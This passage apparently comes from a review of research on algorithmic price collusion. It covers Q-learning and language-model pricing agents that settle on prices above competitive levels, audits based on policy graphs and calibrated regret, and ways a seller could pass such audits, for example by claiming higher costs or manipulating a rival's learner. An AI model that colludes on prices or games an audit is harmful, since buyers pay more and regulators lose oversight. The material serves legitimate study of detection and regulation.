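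Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings of their frozen agents. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the Nash level. The index was barely higher, at 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Two agents that each charged 1.775 with their old partners can fail to reach that price together, because their tables contain different responses to any other pair of prices.

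Collusion survived rematching more often when the agents had less information. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, which forced it to learn simpler patterns, and under some settings these patterns still sustained collusion with new partners. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that agents that never see a rival's price can still learn to punish themselves for price cuts, by going on to charge prices that make the cut unprofitable. A monitor therefore cannot rule out collusion by checking whether the software takes in competitors' prices.

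Rematching also suggests evidence a monitor could look for outside the policies. If agents from separate firms coordinate as soon as they enter a market, the firms probably did not train them independently on different designs. Eschenbaum and colleagues advise authorities to watch for firms that coordinate how they design their algorithms. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that the simulated competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and prices and start at the same moment, and argues that this much synchronisation suggests firms would need an explicit agreement. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that when training settings differ between agents, it is hard for all of them to make high profits. But agents that keep learning in the market could learn to coordinate without any of this.

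### Whether undercutting would pay

One way to test whether punishment makes undercutting unprofitable is to force a single price cut and add up the profits. Den Boer and colleagues built a two-price example in which this test gives the wrong answer.

Sellers A and B both charge the low price after a period in which A undercut B, and the high price otherwise. If a researcher forces A to cut its price once, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A gains 0.03 from the cut and then loses 0.11, so B appears to have deterred A. But A never responds when B undercuts. B could earn about 9% more by charging the low price in every period, so these strategies are not an equilibrium. Forcing B to cut its price would have revealed the problem here, but with 15 prices there are many more departures to test.

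Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first confirmed the original result for a one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%), with an average gain of 0.035 in the first period and later losses worth 0.208. They then asked what an agent could earn by choosing all its later prices to exploit its partner. Once the partner's policy is frozen, this is an ordinary planning problem with 225 situations. Dynamic programming solves it exactly by calculating the best price in each situation, accounting for the situations that follow.

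The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following a best plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. The one-period test misses these gains because it returns the agent to its old policy right after the price cut, whereas the best plan can depart from that policy for as long as that is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices persist because the agents never try the profitable departures.

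The researchers trained their main set of pairs slightly differently from Calvano and colleagues, using a fixed training length and restarting from a random situation every 10,000 periods. They therefore trained five more pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule and repeated the whole audit. The average gain fell to 10.4%, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in all five pairs. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the drop suggests that longer or uninterrupted training removes some of the opportunities to exploit a partner.

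A seller normally couldn't work out such a plan, because it would need to know its rival's entire policy. A monitor could if it had both policies and could estimate demand and costs. An operator with only its own agent's policy and an estimate of its rival's profits could run part of the test by calculating how much a rival could gain by exploiting that agent. A large gain would mean that the agent wasn't deterring undercutting, however it responded to a single price cut. Courthoud proposed a related test that replaces the exact calculation by holding one agent's strategy fixed and letting the other learn to exploit it.

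### The case for genuine collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) defended the view that their agents learn collusive strategies. They call collusion genuine when punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious when the agents simply miss opportunities to earn more. They argue that spurious collusion depends on how agents explore.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used optimistic initialisation, which starts every estimate far too high. When an agent tries a price, the result falls short of the estimate, so the agent lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. It therefore explores without making any random choices. The standard set-up instead starts from neutral estimates and explores at random. The 2023 version of the paper compares the two approaches in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly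 price of 2.

The prices of agents without memory almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when the agents explored at random, but stayed well above it when they used optimistic initialisation. The researchers then gave the agents one period of memory and varied how much they valued the future. Among agents that explored at random, impatient ones priced competitively and patient ones earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when the agents gave almost no weight to the future. Forced price cuts set off punishment among the patient agents that explored at random, but not among the optimistically initialised agents that had no memory or almost no patience.

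This is good evidence that the high prices of randomly exploring agents depend on their looking ahead. If these agents charged high prices only because they failed to notice profitable price cuts, impatient agents should charge high prices too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not test this argument, because all their agents used a discount factor of 0.95.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a patient agent can learn that one kind of price cut is unprofitable without learning much about the alternatives. Late in training, it still occasionally cuts its price at random. Prices then fall, and it lowers its estimate of what that cut earns. An impatient agent in the same episode gives the later losses almost no weight. Neither agent tries long sequences of unusual prices often enough to learn what those sequences would earn.

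Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help stabilise prices against one-period cuts, but they call the deterrence incomplete. They similarly reconcile their results with an earlier finding by Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their pairs of agents had reached an equilibrium in the situations they visited, and that agents were forgoing only 0.2% of their profits on average. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's reading, the 0.2% is calculated by letting each agent improve one price and assuming it then returns to its usual policy. The 17.5% figure comes from letting the agent change its whole policy.

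Forcing a price cut can still help a monitor distinguish agents that react to each other from agents with stale estimates and no memory. However, the test cannot show that high prices would last if a rival searched properly for a better plan.

### Reading the shape of the responses

Calculating the best plan requires the policies and an estimate of demand. Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for signs of collusion that can be found from the policies alone. They start from the strategy graph, which has one point for each situation and one arrow from each point to the situation that comes next.

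They began with a version of the standard market that has only three prices: the Nash price of 1.473, the monopoly price of 1.925 and their midpoint, 1.699. With two sellers, there are nine situations. If both sellers always charge the Nash price, all nine arrows lead to the situation in which both charged it, including the arrow from that situation to itself.

Now suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price if, in the last period, both charged the monopoly price or both charged the Nash price. After any of the other seven situations, both charge the Nash price for one period and then return to the monopoly price. Two arrows therefore lead to the monopoly situation, one from itself and one from the situation in which both charged the Nash price.

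Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, or the average number per situation if the attractor is a cycle. It is 9 in the competitive example and 2 in the collusive one. Maximum betweenness measures the tightest bottleneck on the way back to the attractor. It is the largest number of situations whose paths to the attractor pass through any one situation outside it, counting that situation itself. It is 1 in the competitive example, where every other situation leads directly to the attractor, and 8 in the collusive one, where seven other situations reach the attractor through the Nash situation.

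The three-price game has 101 equilibria across all discount factors. Eschenbaum and Meylahn grouped them by the prices at the attractor with the largest basin.

| Outcome | Equilibria | Average in-degree | Average maximum betweenness | Average steps to the attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 28 | 6.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Both at the middle price | 48 | 4.33 | 5.33 | 1.38 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 25 | 2.48 | 7.52 | 1.96 |

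They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, varying the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.95 to get both competitive and collusive outcomes. Across all pairs, the profit index had a correlation of 0.67 with maximum betweenness, −0.67 with attractor in-degree and 0.57 with the average number of steps. Among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 and a profit index above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, so nearly every path back to the high prices went through one situation. The results were similar for a different learning algorithm with five prices, although the correlation for in-degree was weaker, at −0.41.

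The correlation for betweenness was even higher, 0.73, among the 500 pairs trained at a discount factor of 0.95. It was close to zero at 0.1, where hardly any pairs sustained high profits. In-degree and betweenness, the two main measures, partly overlap as evidence. If only one outside arrow leads into an attractor, every path in from outside must use it, so a very low in-degree produces a very high betweenness.

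### Punishment, or a shape that goes with high prices?

The profit index records how much the sellers earn but not why, so a strong correlation with it doesn't show that the graph measures detect punishment.

The list of equilibria can't settle this, because nearly all of them involve punishment. In 27 of the 28 equilibria in the competitive group, a grim trigger protects a high price. The sellers never return to that price after one of them departs from it, so its basin of attraction is tiny. Eschenbaum and Meylahn take their measurements in the largest basin, which belongs to the Nash price, so their measures can't distinguish these equilibria from competition. The correlation of 0.94 between betweenness and the profit index across the 101 equilibria therefore mainly reflects the difference between punishment that ends and punishment that doesn't. Eschenbaum and Meylahn report that collusion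 is rarely hidden this way in learned policies.

The same shape can appear without effective punishment. If both sellers in the collusive example with nine situations respond to any departure by charging the middle price for one period, instead of the Nash price, before returning to the monopoly price, the betweenness is still 8 and the in-degree still 2. A seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.699 then gains about 0.07 at first and loses only about 0.03 in the next period, so undercutting is profitable. When the response is the Nash price, the loss is about 0.11 and undercutting is unprofitable. A monitor cannot tell these two cases apart from the graph unless prices or profits are attached to it.

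In a further test, Eschenbaum and Meylahn created 500 new pairs from agents they had trained separately, and the average profit index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. When they pooled these with the 500 original pairs, betweenness still had a correlation of 0.69 with the index, but among the rematched pairs alone the correlation was only 0.06. Average betweenness in the rematched pairs was 89 out of 224, so much of the bottleneck remained even though prices were mostly competitive. In-degree had a stronger correlation with the index, at −0.46.

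Betweenness therefore seems to reflect how agents learned to return to high prices with their original partners, and it may remain after the high prices have gone. A more direct test would check whether, among pairs with similar profits, those with tighter bottlenecks leave less to gain from the best undercutting plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated those gains and Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured bottlenecks, but neither study did both.

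Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their measures as a way to decide where to look more closely, and don't offer a cutoff that works across markets. A bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response to a situation that was rare in training.

### Adding prices to the graph

A monitor that can estimate the Nash and monopoly prices can also compare them with the prices that the frozen policies settle into, called attractors. According to Eschenbaum and Meylahn, Zhou's *Beyond price traces* (2026) combines an analysis of price records with an audit of frozen policies, classifies each attractor by its price and the size of its basin (the set of starting states that lead to it), and studies ways to remove attractors with high prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn studied a similar audit question, but their own measures don't include price levels.

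An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes a score of this kind. It converts each attractor's average price to an index on a scale from the Nash price to the monopoly price, takes the amount by which the index exceeds a chosen threshold, and weights this by the share of situations in the basin. Suppose one attractor has an index of 0.7 and 80% of situations lead to it, another is at the Nash price, and the threshold is 0.3. The score would be 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32. The score measures how widely the policies lead to high prices, whether or not punishment is involved. It also gives every situation equal weight, although a settled market may visit only one of them.

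Another anonymous disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), describes how to find the table entries that keep a high-price cycle going and change their estimates just enough for the agent to prefer the best one-period response. The method then redraws the whole graph, because the change may have created a new high-price cycle, and repeats the process until none is left. It requires knowing how the rival will respond, so an operator with access only to its own agent couldn't confirm that the repair had worked.

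### Larger markets and agents that keep learning

These audits are practical partly because the simulated markets are small. With 15 prices and one period of memory, adding a third seller raises the number of situations from 225 to 3,375. A second period of memory raises it to more than 11 million. A monitor could query a sample, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that sampling may miss the situations that reveal a bottleneck. They also doubt that commercial software would use such large tables, so an auditor would first have to find out what information the software responds to.

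The measures do not yet cover policies that choose among prices at random, where one situation can lead to several others. If prices can take any value, the agents may never return to exactly the same situation, so the argument that every path must repeat no longer holds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that forced price rises, scripted opponents and rematching would still work with neural-network agents, but their results come only from Q-learning tables in one simulated market with two sellers.

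Tests on frozen policies also miss what agents would learn if they kept adapting. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that rematched agents could overcome the breakdown in collusion if they continued to learn, although it took many periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put the time that Calvano and colleagues' rematched agents needed at tens of thousands of periods. Every 10,000 periods take about 14 months if prices change hourly, or about a week if they change every minute. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, study an agent that enters the market with a pretrained policy and adapts it during play. A monitor of such an agent would have to repeat its queries as the policy changed, and a clean result would apply only to the version it had tested.

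## What a firm's own records show, and an audit built on them

A firm's own records cover only one side of the market, but they track its agent through every update, unlike a test on a frozen policy.

An operator can log its own prices, sales and costs, along with its rivals' posted prices. It can also log which prices were experiments and, if the software chooses at random, how likely it was to choose each price. If the agent uses a language model, there may also be written reasoning.

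Even the best log doesn't show what the firm would have sold that day at a different price, or how the rival would have responded afterwards, which depends on a policy the firm cannot see. Harrington's two booksellers would have needed both pieces of information to find out why their profits had risen. A firm can learn something about what it would sell at other prices by trying them, but only if it does so in the right way.

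### Price tests that coincide

Suppose a seller in the standard market is choosing between 1.60 and 1.775. Its profit per period depends on what its rival charges:

| | Rival charges 1.60 | Rival charges 1.775 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.60 | 0.273 | 0.353 |
| Seller charges 1.775 | 0.227 | 0.322 |

The lower price earns more in both columns. If the seller tries each price on half the days, and its rival independently does the same, its logged profit will average 0.313 at 1.60 and 0.274 at 1.775, so the seller will correctly choose 1.60.

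If the rival happens to test the same price on the same days, the log contains only two kinds of day, with a profit of 0.273 when the seller charged 1.60 and 0.322 when it charged 1.775. Every entry is accurate, and the higher price looks clearly better. The ranking flips in favor of the higher price once the two sellers' prices match on more than about 72% of days.

*Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies sellers whose software runs price experiments and ignores competitors' prices. Each seller uses a bandit algorithm that charges the price with the highest score, where the score is the average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Because the algorithm makes no random choices, two sellers that start the same way and see the same results will keep choosing the same prices, and neither will learn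 what undercutting earns.

In the main result, long-run prices were at the Nash level when price changes had a small effect on sales compared with random variation, but ended up above it, and could reach the joint monopoly level, when the effect was large. This is probably because random variation in sales can stop the two sellers' prices from moving together. The result is awkward for an operator, which would normally have more confidence in its price tests when the data is clean.

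In Hansen and colleagues' model, the firm does not observe its rival's price. An operator that does observe it can group its test days by the rival's price and compare 1.60 with 1.775 within each group. If the two firms' tests always coincided, no group will contain both prices. The firm can create groups that do by choosing its test days at random.

### Regret as a measure of collusion

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, designed an audit for regulators that also relies on randomised prices. They treat a seller as not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to its market, including its rivals' prices. They measure the distance from that best response by calibrated regret, also called swap regret.

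If the seller's unit cost is c and it would sell x_t(p) at price p in period t, its profit would be

u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p)

A replacement rule σ assigns a new price to each price the seller used. It might replace every 1.775 with 1.60, for example, and leave the others alone. Calibrated regret over T periods is the average gain from the best such rule:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t) ]

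The calculation holds rivals' prices at their actual levels. When both sellers in the standard market charge the Nash price, regret is zero. When both charge 1.775, each has a regret of about 0.031, which is what it would have gained by charging about 1.60 instead. At the monopoly price, regret is about 0.07.

Regret at 1.775 is the same whether the rival would have punished a price cut or ignored it, so the audit avoids the dispute over whether agents have really learned to punish. Agents that punish, agents with stale estimates and sellers misled by coinciding tests all have positive regret at high prices. Stephen Breyer thought a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' reactions when setting prices. A limit on calibrated regret comes close to such an order, and a regulator can check compliance with it.

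It also means that regret isn't necessarily money the firm has lost. If the rival would answer a price cut with its own, as the agents trained by Calvano and colleagues usually did, the firm would gain 0.031 once by moving to 1.60 and lose more later. An operator that finds high regret in its own records may have no commercial reason to act on it.

### Why one replacement price is not enough

A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the single best price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show why this measure isn't strict enough, using an example with two sellers whose unit costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

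Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, earning about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would earn it about 0.177, so it has no external regret. But if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept 0.30, it would earn about 0.191. Only calibrated regret detects that Seller 1 was using its information to serve the low-value buyers while declining to compete for the others.

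Prices can be high even when external regret is low and nobody has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market where one seller uses a common type of learner that judges each price by its performance over the whole history. The other seller can manipulate this learner so that both sellers charge more than the equilibrium price in a constant share of the rounds. Both earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, yet their external regret shrinks to zero.

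### What counts as plausibly non-collusive

A learning agent makes mistakes at first, so the definition requires only that average calibrated regret approach zero as the record gets longer. The regulator doesn't know the seller's cost, so it sets a range of possible costs. The seller is plausibly non-collusive if its average regret approaches zero for at least one cost in that range.

The definition allows sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher on weekdays, and they may all charge more then. Each hotel only has to show that its weekday price was a good response to weekday conditions, and its weekend price to weekend conditions.

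A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a method that Blum and Mansour published in 2007. The software runs a separate learner for each price on its list. In every round it picks one learner at random, and that learner picks the price. The software sets the probabilities so that the chance of picking the learner for 1.60, say, equals the chance of charging 1.60. Each learner keeps regret low for the rounds that belong to its price, which keeps the seller's calibrated regret low. If every seller uses this method, the record of prices approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is a version of the Nash equilibrium in which sellers' prices may be correlated, but no seller gains by departing from the price it has been using.

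### The log and the statistical test

To calculate regret, an auditor needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues ask the seller to log three things in each round: the probability it assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the sales that followed. The auditor doesn't need the rivals' prices or the seller's source code.

The auditor then estimates sales at each price with a propensity score. In a round where the seller charged price p, the estimate for p is the observed sales divided by the probability of charging p. The estimate for every other price in that round is zero. Suppose the software charges 1.60 with 5% probability and sells to 59% of buyers when it does. The estimate for 1.60 is 0.59 / 0.05 = 11.8 in those rounds and zero in the rest, so it averages 0.59 across all rounds.

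This works because the draw is independent of the rival's price in that round, so the rounds at 1.60 are a fair sample of market conditions. Coinciding price tests lack this independence. The estimate would be wrong in the same way if two sellers' programs shared a source of random numbers, so an auditor would want to know how each program makes its draws. The auditors suggest that a seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew each price from the probabilities it logged.

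The auditor next estimates the regret at each cost in the allowed range and takes the lowest value. It adds a margin of error, which is larger when the seller rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target r.

The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p_max is the highest one, π is the lowest probability the seller gave to any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With this much data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability of at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every allowed cost fails with the same probability.

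With 10 prices, a highest price of 1, a target of 0.05, a minimum probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 6.8 billion rounds. If each round is one visitor to a website, only the largest online sellers could collect that much data, and a petrol station that changes its prices a few times a day never could. A target of 0.05 is also loose, since two agents that both charge 1.775 in the standard market have a regret of only 0.031. Halving the target quadruples the number of rounds.

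The formula covers the worst case, in which demand can change in any way from round to round, so a test for a steadier market might need far less data. Hartline and colleagues list the data requirement as one limitation of their method and leave a more efficient test as an open problem.

### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit requires a seller to give every price on the list some chance of being chosen in every round, which many competitive sellers don't do. A shop may use 2.99 and never 3.00, or know from experience that some prices make no sense. Firms may also not have the exact probabilities with which they choose prices, or may not want to hand them over.

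The 2025 version removes this requirement by making the least favourable assumption about any price the seller never tried. Sales should not rise when the price does, so sales at an untried price can't exceed sales at the nearest lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought. The result is pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with the log.

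Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 1 can charge 1.50, 1.70 or 1.80. It usually charges 1.80, sells to 40% of buyers and earns 0.32. It occasionally charges 1.50 and sells to 50%, but it never tries 1.70. The auditor therefore has to allow for the possibility that the seller would also sell to 50% at 1.70, which would earn 0.35, so the seller has a pessimistic regret of 0.03 in each round at 1.80. If it tried 1.70 and sold to 44%, it would earn 0.308 there and that regret would disappear.

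Hartline and colleagues prove that some caution of this kind is unavoidable. No estimator can recover the true regret from every possible log, because a log with gaps is consistent with more than one value. They choose to err only against the seller, so that missing data never makes a colluding seller look competitive, and the seller has to supply enough evidence to clear itself.

This strongly affects agents that have settled on one price and stopped experimenting, as many in the simulations did. The auditor has to assume that any lower price on the list would have sold to everyone. Under that assumption, an agent that always charged 1.775 and earned 0.32 could have earned 0.60 by charging 1.60, which it never tried. It would fail the audit even if 1.775 were the competitive price.

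If a firm can't provide probabilities, the refined audit can estimate them from how often the firm used each price in a window of time. This requires the software to change its behaviour slowly, which the auditors can't yet check from the data.

### High prices without threats

The audit assesses one seller at a time, and a seller can pass in a market with very high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example.

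Two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. The buyer will pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller, so the competitive price is close to zero. Seller A uses a no-regret learner, whose external regret shrinks to zero whatever its rival does. Seller B draws its price at random from a fixed distribution regardless of what A does, so it cannot be threatening A.

Suppose B is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0.5. A therefore learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25. B undercuts A half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although neither seller reacts to the other in a way that could count as punishment.

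B can do better with the best fixed distribution of prices, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed. They found that each seller then earns about 0.37. With 100 possible prices, B's price exceeds any price p from 0.36 to 0.98 with a probability of roughly 0.37/p, so A earns the same amount, about 0.37, at every price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes 0.98 the most profitable price for A. A then charges 0.98, B usually undercuts it, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

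B could earn much more in any single round by charging just below 0.98. But if it did so every time, A would learn to undercut it, and prices would fall. B's occasional low prices make undercutting less attractive to A.

This case has neither a scheme of rewards and punishments nor a failure to optimise, though Calvano and colleagues had argued that high prices come from one or the other. If A's learner also keeps calibrated regret low, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm.

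An audit of the two sellers would give these results:

| B's pricing | Average price paid | A's profit | B's profit | A's calibrated regret | B's calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any price equally likely | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | about 0 | about 0.37 |
| Best fixed distribution | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.37 | about 0 | about 0.60 |

A passes, because its price is the best response to B's. B fails badly, because with A's prices held fixed it should always have undercut them. Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit is meant to exclude collusive outcomes, whatever caused them, and that it would catch the manipulating seller. In these markets, two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while charging more than the competitive price.

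The reply is correct, but it depends on auditing everyone. An operator in A's position could audit its own agent, get a clean result and still profit from prices far above the competitive level. B doesn't need a learning agent, because a person with a list of random numbers could follow its strategy. A law that required audits only of learning software might therefore not cover B.

Failing the audit doesn't prove that B intended any of this. Hartline notes that a seller that commits to a high price to lead the market looks the same in the data as one that charges it out of ignorance. The audit classifies both as non-competitive but doesn't determine whether either is colluding.

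Other results suggest that such outcomes depend on B choosing its strategy with some care. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in the same market become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret learners that choose prices based on their average past performance. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds that prices that are already high are fragile when one seller defects to a no-regret strategy.

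### Passing with a higher cost

Even if a regulator audits every seller, they can all charge high prices and pass if the regulator accepts costs that are too high. In the standard market, a seller with a unit cost of about 1.35 would maximize its profit by charging 1.775 when its rival charges 1.775. The true unit cost is 1, but a regulator that considers 1.35 plausible would find no regret.

Hartline and colleagues tested whether this happens with ordinary learning agents. They ran two Q-learning agents without memory for a million rounds in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The agents mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the equilibrium that is best for the sellers. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor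 who knew the cost would flag the seller, but one who allowed costs up to 0.3 would not. The software had the correct cost throughout.

The experiment compares the estimated regret with the threshold, without the margin of error that the full test adds. With 19 prices, random choices in 1% of rounds and 95% confidence, that margin would be about 150 after a million rounds, but no seller in this market can earn even 1 per round. Every seller would fail the full test only because there is too little data.

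To address the cost problem, the auditors propose investigating what costs are reasonable in the market. They present the audit as a per se rule in US law, meaning that failing the audit is illegal without any inquiry into the effects. But setting the range of reasonable costs would need the more detailed, case-by-case analysis known as the rule of reason. They also suggest that outside vendors could be required to log the costs their customers enter.

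A firm auditing itself knows its own costs, so it doesn't have this problem. It can also record rivals' prices, and may know enough about demand to estimate regret with far fewer experiments. Its audit could be more informative than a regulator's, although the firm has less reason than a regulator to act on the result.

Sellers could also pass the audit by agreeing to act as if their costs were higher, or by ignoring information that would lead them to charge less. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that regulators already face the same problem with human sellers.

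A seller with poor software may also fail the audit even though it colludes with nobody. It may even fail for charging too little, unless a lower cost would explain its prices. The auditors think this is acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one.

### Who pays for the experiments

A firm can make existing software auditable without rewriting it. In a small share of rounds, the firm charges a price drawn at random from the full list, and otherwise follows the software's recommendation. Hartline and colleagues prove that this adds at most k × π to the regret when the highest possible price is 1. The firm needs enough random prices to make the test accurate, but each one also adds slightly to its regret.

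In the standard market, giving each of the 15 prices a 1% chance means the seller sets a random price in 15% of periods. Against a rival at the Nash price, a random price earns about 0.175 on average instead of 0.223, so the experiments would cost the seller roughly 3% of its profit. Customers would also pay more in most of the experiments, because 13 of the 15 prices are above the Nash price. The 2025 version reduces these costs by letting a firm leave out prices that it can show would not have been profitable even under the pessimistic assumption.

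Lawmakers have mostly taken a different approach. San Francisco has banned automated rent-setting, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would restrict communication between algorithms. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also rule out competitive learning.

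Their proof includes an example of a learner with three actions, which pay 0.5, −1 and 0 in the first half of the game and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. No single action earns more than zero over the whole game. A learner with no calibrated regret has to take the first action at the start and switch to the second for at least half of the remaining rounds, which earns it at least 0.25 per round on average. It does better than any fixed action because its past results contain information about current payoffs. When the other side is also a learner, some of that information comes from the other learner's behaviour.

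The proof relies on specially constructed games, which the researchers acknowledge may not be representative. It still shows that a regulator can't treat every useful correlation between two agents as a sign of collusion. The researchers favour statistical tests on data from deployed agents, legal protection for firms that pass them, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data that combines competitors' sensitive information. The legal protection would give firms a reason to keep the logs and pay for the experiments.

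## Language-model pricing agents and their written reasoning

A pricing agent that runs on a language model can write down why it chose each price, which may give its operator a kind of log that a Q-learning table can't provide. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It takes written instructions, called a prompt, and returns written output. It can start setting prices without first going through hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted pricing tools of this kind.

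Fish and colleagues put pairs of language-model agents in the standard market for 300 periods, or 12.5 days of hourly prices. Each period, an agent receives its unit cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. Its only other memory is the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. The agent then writes out its reasoning, updates the plans and insights, and sets a price. Nobody tells it the demand formula or that its rival is a program, and the two agents can't exchange messages.

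### Two prompts and two price levels

The researchers compared two prompts. Both tell the agent to put the user's long-run profit first and to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead allows risky or aggressive tests and mentions that pricing below a competitor usually increases the quantity sold. Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

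GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices above the Nash price of 1.473 under both prompts, with 21 runs per prompt. Prices under the undercutting prompt averaged 1.689 over the last 50 periods, or 0.48 on the price index. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, some above the monopoly price of 1.925, and to total profits close to the monopoly level.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Profits averaged 43% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, whereas two sellers that both charged 1.79 would earn profits about 89% of the way there. So either the runs differed a lot, or the two sellers in a run often charged different prices.

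An operator who read these two prompts would have little reason to expect such different prices. Only the undercutting prompt states that lower prices sell more, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because agents with either prompt said the same when asked directly, in 20 out of 20 trials. The researchers also added to the undercutting prompt that profit now is better than profit later. The average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, although in theory this addition should weaken collusion. The agents' plans were also 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

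Asking the model isn't a reliable check either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not. Two competing merchants could each get that answer, use the model in good faith and still end up with high prices.

### Plans that mention price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans for "price war" or "pricing war" and found 239 sentences with either phrase. They then used a program that compares the meanings of sentences to sort these by whether they were closer to avoiding a price war or to starting one. In 221 of them, the agent seemed to want to avoid a price war, and about 60% of those came from agents given the profit prompt.

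This shows that the text was correlated with the prices, but not that it affected them. To test whether it did, the researchers went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and asked for a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Erasing the insights could have caused some of the change, but the same procedure with sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so what the agent wrote in its plan did affect its prices.

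The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt and by only 0.020 with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, usually without writing it down. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 sentences mentioned price wars, so an operator who read a sample of the plans could easily have missed them.

The researchers also estimated how closely each agent followed its rival's last price. A rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a price about 0.010 lower in the next period with the profit prompt, and 0.002 lower with the undercutting prompt. The researchers consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but the average response looks too weak to deter undercutting. A seller that cut its price from 1.775 to 1.60 for one period would gain 0.031. A response of the size estimated for the profit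 prompt would then cost it about 0.02 in total, even allowing for how long the agents' price changes lasted. The agents might respond more strongly to a large cut than this average suggests. They might also keep prices high because they mention the risk of a price war in their plans, even though their rival would never start one.

### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

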